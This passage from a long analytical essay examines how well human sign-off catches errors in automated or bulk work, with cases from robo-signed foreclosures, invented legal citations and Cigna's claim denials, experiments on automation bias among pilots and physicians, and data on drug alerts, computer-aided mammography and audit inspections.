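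The pilot at the controls told investigators he had been "very concerned" about landing without the airport's electronic glide-path guidance, which was out of service. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, he also suggested that deference to his instructor had made him reluctant to break off the approach. The instructor noticed the problem too late to be the extra check that supporters of crew requirements usually describe, and his presence may have made the other pilot less willing to act on his own doubts.

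The investigators wanted Asiana's pilots to have more opportunities to fly manually, according to the workplace-safety magazine ISHN, and they called for a better warning when an aircraft is too low and slow. They did not treat the crash as one crew's mistake. Of the NTSB's 27 recommendations, four went to Asiana and 15 to the FAA. The South Korean government suspended the airline's San Francisco route for 45 days as punishment.

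### Sworn statements at one a minute

In about half of American states, a lender usually has to go to court to take a borrower's home. It proves the debt partly through an affidavit, a written statement in which an employee swears to know the relevant facts. When millions of borrowers fell behind after 2007, the companies that collected mortgage payments could produce these documents quickly by computer, but the courts still required a human signature.

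Jeffrey Stephan signed for GMAC Mortgage, one of the largest of these companies. In sworn testimony in 2009 and 2010 he put his output at up to 10,000 documents a month, which in a month of 21 working days comes to:

- 10,000 / 21 = about 476 signatures a day;
- (8 × 60) / 476 = about one minute for each.

The GMAC employee who signed the foreclosure affidavits checked little beyond the amounts owed. He did not read the affidavits through or sign them in front of a notary, although they stated that he had signed before one. A lawyer defending Nicolle Bradbury, a Maine homeowner, got him to describe this under oath. In September 2010, GMAC halted evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders soon suspended foreclosures too. Newspapers used the term "robo-signing" for this practice, in which people signed machine-drafted documents with little checking.

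Stephan could in theory have refused to sign any document he had not verified, but his employer, GMAC, set a pace at which properly verifying even a tenth of them would have left a backlog within days. A Florida court had already sanctioned GMAC in 2006 over an affidavit whose signer did not know the facts, and the company had promised to change its practices.

In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent, reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of the money went to relief for borrowers, such as reducing what they owed, and about $1.5 billion went in cash to people who had lost their homes. The settlement also covered other abuses, so the total doesn't show how much was for the false signatures. It required signers to have personal knowledge of what they swore to and banned pay schemes that rewarded volume at the expense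 of care. Prosecutors charged few individuals. The best-known defendant was Lorraine Brown, who ran a document company whose staff had forged signatures on more than a million documents. She was sentenced to five years in prison in 2013.

The lenders argued that most of the borrowers had stopped paying. This was probably true, so careful signers would have stopped only a minority of the foreclosures. But the courts relied on the affidavits to identify that minority, and signers spent only a minute on each one, even when the lender had recorded the borrower's payments wrongly.

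### An audit firm with 1,500 filings

In May 2024 the SEC charged BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm, and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with what it called massive fraud. Between January 2021 and June 2023, companies used the firm's audits and reviews in more than 1,500 filings, or more than two every working day. The SEC found that the work did not meet auditing standards in at least three-quarters of the filings.

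Staff had copied the previous year's working papers for a client, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and falsely stated that Borgers and a second reviewer had approved the work. Inspectors normally examine these papers to check whether an auditor did the job. A firm willing to invent them can satisfy a rule that requires records as easily as a rule that requires only a signature.

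The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and the SEC permanently barred both from auditing the companies it regulates. Unlike Stephan, Borgers owned his firm, so the punishment fell on the person who had set the workload. He could have taken fewer clients or hired more people, and he profited from doing neither. Hundreds of his clients had to find new auditors, and some had to pay for new audits of old accounts.

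### Citations that did not exist

Lawyers who sign a filing in an American federal court certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury case in New York, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for his research and drafted a brief that cited six decisions the software had invented. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca did not look up the cases, and the airline's lawyers could not find them when they searched.

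The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He did not object to lawyers using AI, but said the existing rules gave them a gatekeeping role. Courts imposed larger penalties as the problem spread. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, after concluding that fines were not deterring others.

Bainbridge's argument that people cannot check a superior machine does not excuse these lawyers, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two. Unlike other signers, they had the information they needed, the authority to delete a citation, and usually enough time, but they did not check. Some probably assumed that a colleague had already done so, as Duncan and Havens each assumed about the other.

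Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It contained about 500 cases worldwide by early November 2025, and he was adding several a day. Many of them involve people who represented themselves, so the total can't be read as the number of lawyers involved or sanctioned. The database also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed.

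Invented citations come to light partly because the opposing side in a lawsuit gains by finding them. Robo-signing went on for years partly because many homeowners facing foreclosure had no lawyer and never contested the case. Investors in BF Borgers' clients had even less opportunity to check the audits, because they could not see the working papers. The number of failures that become public in each field therefore depends on who is checking as well as on how carefully people sign.

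### Citicorp Center and the checks that worked

Failures like these can show how a sign-off breaks down, but not how often. Estimating the rate would require counting the mistakes signers caught, and nobody has a reason to investigate when an engineer corrects a weak connection on a shop drawing. Hindsight also makes each missed check look more decisive than it was. The Missouri Court of Appeals acknowledged that any one of the Hyatt engineers' lapses might have done no harm without the others.

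In one of the few well-documented rescues, an engineer corrected his own approved work. William LeMessurier was the structural engineer for Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan that opened in 1977. The tower stands on columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners, with large diagonal braces to resist the wind. In 1978 a student's questions led him to recheck the design. He had originally checked for wind blowing straight at each face. Now he calculated that wind blowing at a corner would increase the force in some of the braces by 40 percent.

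That would have mattered less if the joints in the braces had been welded, as he had first intended. The steel contractor had proposed cheaper bolts, and his office had agreed. The bolts had to resist only the pull of the wind minus the weight of the building pressing down, so a modest increase in the wind force could greatly increase the force on them. With illustrative numbers:

- original calculation: 100 (wind) − 75 (weight) = 25;
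- wind 40 percent stronger: 140 − 75 = 65, an increase of 160 percent.

LeMessurier found an increase of 160 percent. As at the Hyatt, engineers had accepted a change in a connection to make the steelwork easier or cheaper without calculating how it would affect the forces. He calculated that a storm of the kind New York could expect about once in 16 years might bring down the tower if a power cut disabled the device that damped its swaying.

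LeMessurier could have kept quiet, but he told the architect and the bank. From August 1978, crews worked at night to weld steel plates over about 200 joints. He kept his licence, and his insurers paid the bank $2 million. No rule had made him look again, and he had missed the problem when he gave his original approval. His position as the responsible engineer gave him the knowledge to understand the students' question and enough standing to persuade a bank to repair a new skyscraper.

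The public learned of the repair only in 1995, when Joe Morgenstern described it in *The New Yorker*. Engineers still disagree about how much danger there was. Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology later modelled a tower of this design and did not find that winds against its corners were worse than winds against its faces. If they are right, a collapse may have been less likely than LeMessurier believed after his second look at the design.

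## Experiments on people who check automated work

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can plant errors in a machine's output and count how many of those errors people catch. The main experiments put students or pilots in simulated cockpits, or gave physicians test cases along with a computer's opinion.

### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, defines two types of error that automation bias produces. People make a commission error when they follow a machine's instruction without checking it or despite other evidence against it. They make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the machine did not report it.

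In the first experiment, 80 students flew a simplified simulator for a little over an hour. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

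Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The events were therefore easy to see, and the aid itself made people less watchful. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

The students did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82 percent when its announcements and instructions were each about 94 percent reliable. Those who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both types. A checker can therefore doubt a machine and still rely on it to do the monitoring.

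### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when one image in a hundred did, partly because they had learned to give up sooner on each image.

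A signer who reviews a reliable machine with an error rate of 1 percent will find, on average, at most one mistake in 100 items, so checking each item carefully seems to achieve very little. The signer's mind also has more opportunity to wander. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked airline pilots in a simulator about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time when they used the autopilot and 6.9 percent of the time when they flew by hand from the basic instruments.

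### Which flying skills fade

The same experiment tested Bainbridge's prediction that people who only monitor a machine lose the skill to take over from it. The 16 volunteers were professional Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. The researchers took away one automated system after another, while a second pilot carried out orders but offered no advice.

The 16 pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and its steering guidance switched off. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying. Without the flight-management computer, only one completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant navigation error. Seven misjudged by miles where to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

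Casner and colleagues then disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 kept following it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. The five who never compared it with the other altimeters all strayed from their altitude. The last failure blocked the speed sensors, as ice had done on Air France 447. Fifteen pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Most lowered the nose at the first warning, unlike the Air France co-pilot.

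Bainbridge was therefore only partly right about these pilots. They had mostly kept the manual skills she worried about, but had become worse at keeping track of the flight and diagnosing faults, which are the skills sign-off depends on. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also set off more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76), which suggests that active monitoring preserves these skills. But with only 16 pilots, the link could have another cause, and the researchers had to infer the decline because nobody had tested the pilots before they moved to automated aircraft.

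### Physicians who receive wrong advice

*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) reports the clearest experiment on ECGs. Thirty residents, physicians in specialist training, read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation.

| Residents' readings | Without the computer's reading | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings read correctly where the computer was right | 53.1 percent | 68.1 percent |
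| Findings read correctly where the computer was wrong | 56.7 percent | 48.3 percent |
| Agreement with the computer's wrong reading | 34.6 percent | 67.7 percent |

Chance could explain the fall in the second row but not the rise in the third. Seeing a wrong reading made residents about twice as likely to give the same one. Even without seeing it, they made the computer's mistake 34.6 percent of the time. Some traces are hard for both people and machines, and a human check adds less on those than it would if the two made unrelated mistakes.

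Wrong advice can also affect a decision without changing the signed reading, so an audit of the readings alone would miss the harm. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, researchers gave 105 residents the same ECG, some with a wrong computer interpretation. The wrong interpretation did not change how the residents read the ECG, but 30 percent of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10 percent of the others. The trial used a single ECG, so the size of the effect may differ for other ECGs.

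*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

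| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The gap in accuracy between images with right and wrong suggestions overstates the harm done by the wrong ones, because part of it reflects the help readers got from the right ones.

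Experts did better in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at brain scans for bulges in the arteries, and the AI falsely marked healthy vessels in some of them. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings of those scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. However, research on pilots has found that the more experienced ones are more prone to omission errors.

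Wrong advice can also mislead reviewers when they believe a person wrote it. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice made the physicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. A senior engineer who reviews a junior colleague's drawings may therefore face much the same risk as one who reviews a computer's.

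Researchers have since repeated these experiments with large language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. One group could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other group's recommendations contained errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. Participants did not have to use the recommendations, but about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

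The group with planted errors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the other group. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors did no damage in the three cases that had none, the loss in the other three was about twice as large:

14 / 0.5 = 28 percentage points.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, incorrect AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

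### When the signer makes the total worse

A signer can also change outputs that were right. If N is the number of items, e the machine's error rate, c the catch rate and f the share of right outputs that the signer wrongly changes, then

errors after sign-off = N × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f].

Suppose a machine processes 10,000 items and gets 1 percent of them wrong, which makes 100 errors. A signer with a catch rate of 60 percent, about the rate in the Swedish ECG study, removes 60 and leaves 40. If the signer also spoils 1 percent of the 9,900 right outputs, that adds 99 errors. The total is then 139, which is more than the machine made alone. The signer breaks even at

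f = 60 / 9,900 = about 0.6 percent.

The break-even point falls as the machine improves. The next table uses the same 60 percent catch rate and the assumption that the signer spoils 0.5 percent of correct outputs.

| Machine's error rate | Errors before sign-off | Caught | Spoiled | Errors after sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,000 | 600 | 45 | 445 |
| 1 percent | 100 | 60 | about 50 | about 90 |
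| 0.1 percent | 10 | 6 | about 50 | about 54 |

The same signer halves the number of errors from the worst machine but multiplies the number from the best machine by five. These figures overstate the signer's benefit if, as is likely, people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. But the table also counts every error equally. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongly changed output, the signer who caught 60 errors and spoiled 99 correct outputs still prevented much more harm than they caused. Where the signer can refuse an output but not change it, a mistaken refusal may cause only a delay.

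Students in Skitka's experiment who used the automated aid averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, almost the same as the aid's own 88. They responded correctly to about 5.6 of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but got about 5 of the other 88 wrong. Students without the aid averaged 83.68.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide enough detail to do the same sum for physicians. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology made 736 decisions on multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with its sources, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's, and abandoned 23 right ones. From the published counts, one can work out what CORA would have scored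 alone:

- CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 percent) and wrong in 92;
- physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, a catch rate of about 34 percent;
- they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 that CORA had got right, or about 10 percent;
- total errors were therefore 92 for CORA alone and 61 + 67 = 128 for the physicians with CORA.

The physicians would have made 36 fewer errors if they had approved every answer CORA gave. Their final answer was wrong in 67 cases where CORA was right. In 61 of these, they had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to CORA's, so too much caution caused more errors than too much trust did.

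Other trials had similar results. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

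All these trials used prepared questions or written cases. A practicing physician also has to decide what to ask and examine, and may know things about the patient that the model is never given. The results are therefore strong evidence against requiring a physician to approve each answer to a well-posed question, but much weaker evidence against having a physician in charge of the patient.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

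Skitka's second experiment compared several simple remedies. She put 144 students in the same kind of simulator, half of the crews with one person and half with two. She told some that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they had to. A third group received training on omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of each group also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

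Only the training about errors reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed. Students who received it followed 2.59 of the six, against 3.84 with ordinary training. Students ordered to verify followed 3.31, which was not reliably better than ordinary training, and the on-screen reminder made no difference. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This is discouraging for rules that simply tell a signer to check, since such rules are more like the order to verify than like the training.

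In the published version of the experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that pairs were as likely as single students to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. This result may not fully apply to real two-person crews, because the co-pilots were students who also had up to 75 multiplication problems to do, and only the pilot could press the buttons. But real co-pilots have other duties too, and a related simulation with professional crews also found automation bias. Neither experiment tested what happens when a pilot collapses, which is one of the better reasons for having a second pilot.

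Accountability has produced mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some professional pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, did check the automation more and make fewer errors, though this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. But in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), the same team found that students made fewer errors if they had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes only among students who were not held accountable.

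Professional pilots are already accountable for their flights, which may be why an experimenter's further demand for accountability had so little effect on them. If so, a required signature will change behaviour most when the requirement is new, or when the signer expects somebody to ask about a particular decision.

A signer who judges the case before seeing the machine's answer has something to compare it with. Chanda's physicians did this, and when they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases. They abandoned their right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

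No group in that study saw CORA's answer first, so it does not show how much the order helped. Everett and colleagues did compare AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion, and both improved on conventional resources. Judging first would keep the signer's skills in use, but the signer would have to do the whole task, which would take up most of the time that automation had saved.

Explanations have helped less than many policymakers hope. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, which made their diagnoses less accurate. *AI Consilium* reports that adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also describes a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

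Experiencing actual failures seems more promising. In simulator experiments, a failure of the aid changed people's later behaviour more than a run of correct advice did, and people with information about a system's errors checked its output more thoroughly. But failures in training may not prepare people for unfamiliar ones. Casner's pilots who practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the three failures no better than the others. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that training and new procedures cannot address every cause of what looks like over-reliance. For instance, a checker may treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, which is reasonable if the machine is usually right.

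### An hour in the laboratory and a career

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two and included far more errors than a signer would normally see. Skitka's aid failed on 12 percent of events, Dratsch's suggestions were wrong 30 percent of the time after the practice set, and half the cases in Pakistan contained planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) warns against applying Dratsch's figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and unusually unreliable. People who see so many errors should become suspicious, so a signer who sees one mistake a month may do worse than the participants.

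Participants also had plenty of time. The physicians in Pakistan had 12.5 minutes per case, while the GMAC employee who signed foreclosure affidavits had about one minute for each. Laboratory catch rates are therefore a poor guide to how many errors the same people would catch with the same software in a busy office.

Other differences favour the professional. A volunteer who gives a wrong answer in an experiment harms nobody and cannot lose a licence over it. A physician who has used the same ECG software for ten years may also know which of its diagnoses to distrust, which a volunteer cannot learn in an afternoon. Physicians at Cedars-Sinai perhaps had this knowledge when they removed many of the software's findings of old heart damage. Physicians can also talk to the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that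 most randomised trials of language models have used fixed written cases, and it instead tested advice given during simulated consultations.

Years of practice can also make a signer worse at checking. After a decade without a serious failure, a signer could come to believe that checking is pointless, and skills may fade too slowly for any short trial to detect. Casner's experiment comes closest to measuring these effects, since its pilots had spent most of their careers in automated aircraft, but a proper test would follow the same people for years and compare them with colleagues who still did the work by hand.

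## Measurements of signers at work

Unlike experimenters, employers rarely plant errors to test their signers. They more often record how fast signers work and how often signers disagree with the machine.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

In many American states, an insurer's doctor, called a medical director, must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records and use their own expertise. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that medical directors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

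The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". For each test or treatment, its software has a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, who can deny a whole batch with one electronic signature. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

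The reporters got their figures from internal Cigna documents and checked them with former employees. A monthly spreadsheet listed how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled, and former doctors said these were all denials. One doctor had 121,000 in two months. The time this would take depends on the time per claim:

- at 1.2 seconds each: 121,000 × 1.2 / 3,600 = about 40 hours;
- at 4 minutes each: 121,000 × 4 / 60 = about 8,070 hours, or four years of full-time work.

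Four minutes is the time Cigna's spreadsheet gave for a request to approve an expensive treatment in advance.

Cigna replied that it used PxDx only for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that patients had already received, and that it automatically paid 94 percent of the claims the system processed. In a 2025 court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial.

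The dispute is about the 6 percent of claims that needed a doctor's review, so the 94 percent figure, which covers claims no doctor needed to see, does not answer the criticism. Cigna's better argument is that the task is simple, and a doctor who has seen the same mismatch many times can recognise it quickly. But the state rules required a doctor in order to add medical judgement, and a doctor who only confirms that two codes do not match adds nothing to the software's check.

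One patient's case shows how that judgement could have changed a decision. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed the deficiency his doctor suspected. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and reversed the denial. One reversal is weak evidence of how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal, so nobody was likely to recheck the rest.

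The old review process had also protected patients because it was expensive. Former executives said that the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so Cigna paid many cheap claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which was less than a careful review would have cost. Bulk signing made these denials profitable without removing the requirement for a doctor's signature.

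Cigna also timed doctors who reviewed more complicated cases. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, worked out how the company apparently calculated the score it gave each medical director:

score = (number of cases × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked.

This formula reproduced the scores of 87 percent of the doctors on the spreadsheet and came within two percentage points for nearly all the others. Managers told one of the doctors, Debby Day, to raise her score to at least 70 percent or risk dismissal. Day said she worked slowly because the nurses who prepared the files made mistakes. In one file, a nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's. In another, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck scan when the patient had injured a hip. Day asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but said nobody would tell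 her.

Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it expected thorough reviews from its doctors. It denied that speed encouraged denials, arguing that approving every claim would be faster. Another former medical director disagreed, saying that the nurses supplied wording a doctor could paste into a denial. The motives are hard to establish, but managers had a spreadsheet that measured speed precisely, and Day's questions about accuracy went unanswered.

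### The lawsuit and the laws that followed

Cigna customers sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and violated state law. Cigna had promised in its insurance plans that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and it argued that PxDx met this condition because doctors approved the denials. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

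At that stage, the judge had to assume that the customers' allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure. Three of the six customers could not pursue the claims about PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their cases and they had no evidence that it had. The facts were still in dispute in August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed finishing their written arguments in March 2027 over whether the case could cover other customers, and an earlier order had scheduled the trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

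Legislators have moved faster than the courts. A California law in force since January 2025 bars health insurers from relying solely on AI or algorithms to deny care as unnecessary, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on AI and denials in 2025. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports that seven more states followed in 2026, and most of them require a qualified person to make or approve the final denial.

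A ban on AI as the sole basis for a denial would not necessarily stop a doctor from signing off on 50 denials in ten seconds. Utah's law comes closer to preventing this by requiring the reviewer's independent medical judgement, and it also makes insurers publish their approval and denial statistics. Maryland now requires quarterly reports of denials and lets its insurance commissioner investigate large increases. A regulator could use such figures to spot a new bulk-denial system, but would need to reopen individual cases to learn whether the denials were justified.

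The definition of AI may matter too. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". If a court agreed, a law limited to AI and algorithms might not cover PxDx. California's older rule avoids this problem by allowing only a competent health professional to deny care, whatever technology the insurer uses.

State laws also have limited reach. InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results* reports that 156 million people are in employer-sponsored plans. A federal law governs these plans, although states can regulate the insurance policies that some employers buy. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding most state AI laws, according to KFF Health News.

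### Why clinicians dismiss drug alerts

Medical directors at Cigna seem to have agreed with the software almost every time. Clinicians, by contrast, dismiss most of the warnings that prescribing software gives them about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and unsuitable doses.

Isaac and colleagues (2009) examined 233,537 alerts shown to clinicians in three American states. The clinicians accepted only 9.2 percent of the drug interaction warnings and 23 percent of the allergy warnings. Rejecting a warning can be reasonable, because the clinician often has information that the software lacks. The software may warn about a combination that the patient has taken safely for years, or about a risk that the clinician is already monitoring with blood tests.

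Nanji and colleagues (2014) went further and had reviewers judge whether a sample of the overrides was appropriate. They studied 157,483 alerts to outpatient clinicians, who dismissed 52.6 percent of them. On average the reviewers considered about half of the overrides appropriate, but two kinds of alert had very different results:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
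|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4 percent | 92 percent | about 6 percent |
| Dose or drug unsuited to the patient's kidneys | 78.0 percent | 12 percent | about 69 percent |

The last column shows the share of all alerts that clinicians overrode inappropriately, calculated by multiplying the override rate by the share of overrides that were inappropriate. Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A manager could not have seen this difference from the override rates alone.

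Frequent useless alerts can also lead clinicians to dismiss later ones without reading them. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions but displayed it differently. One interrupted clinicians in the same way for every interaction, while the other varied the alert with the interaction's severity. Clinicians accepted 10 percent of warnings about moderately severe interactions at the first hospital and 29 percent at the second. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that better alerts can achieve some of the improvement managers usually seek through training.

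### Computer-aided mammography

A radiologist who misses a breast cancer usually learns of it only if the patient comes back. Researchers can find missed cancers by linking mammograms to cancer registries, which record who received a diagnosis over the following year. They used this method to measure how computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software, affected radiologists in ordinary practice.

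Computer-aided detection software marked suspicious areas on a mammogram after the radiologist had looked at it, and the radiologist then decided whether to call the woman back. The FDA approved the first such system in 1998. Medicare began paying extra for its use a few years later, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which had adopted the software. At those seven, the results before and after were:

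| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists flagged | 80.4 percent | 84.0 percent |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 90.2 percent | 87.2 percent |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Chance could easily explain the first and third changes, but not the second. For every 1,000 healthy women screened, about 30 more got a false alarm, and the biopsy rate rose by nearly a fifth. Even if radiologists dismissed most of the software's marks, acting on a few of the false ones would have led them to call back many healthy women.

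Some of these facilities had recently adopted the software, and most of the mammograms were on film. Lehman and colleagues (2015) therefore studied digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009, 495,818 read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software. They also cleared almost the same share of healthy women.

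Among 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software, the share of cancers flagged was 83.3 percent with it and 89.6 percent without it. Some may have been less careful when the software marked nothing, as the students in Skitka's simulator were when their automated aid gave no alert. But the software was not assigned at random, so differences between the clinics or patients could explain part of the gap.

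The two studies covered technology that is now outdated, and newer AI for breast screening has done better in trials. They are still a warning about evidence, because the software had looked useful in earlier tests and Medicare paid for it on millions of mammograms before anyone had a good measure of what radiologists did with it.

### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, reviews audits that have already been signed. It inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies and every three years if they audit fewer. Inspectors record a serious deficiency when they conclude from the working papers that the auditor signed without enough evidence to support the opinion.

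Such a deficiency is a fault in the auditor's checking, and PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte that it does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were materially wrong. The measure therefore reflects the quality of the checking unusually closely, because inspectors can cite a careless auditor even when the client's books happen to be accurate.

The share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency has changed a great deal at the four largest firms, known as the Big Four. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* provides the figures up to 2024, and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) provides the last.

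| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 percent |
| 2021 | 16 percent |
| 2022 | 26 percent |
| 2023 | 26 percent |
| 2024 | 20 percent |
| 2025 | 8 percent |

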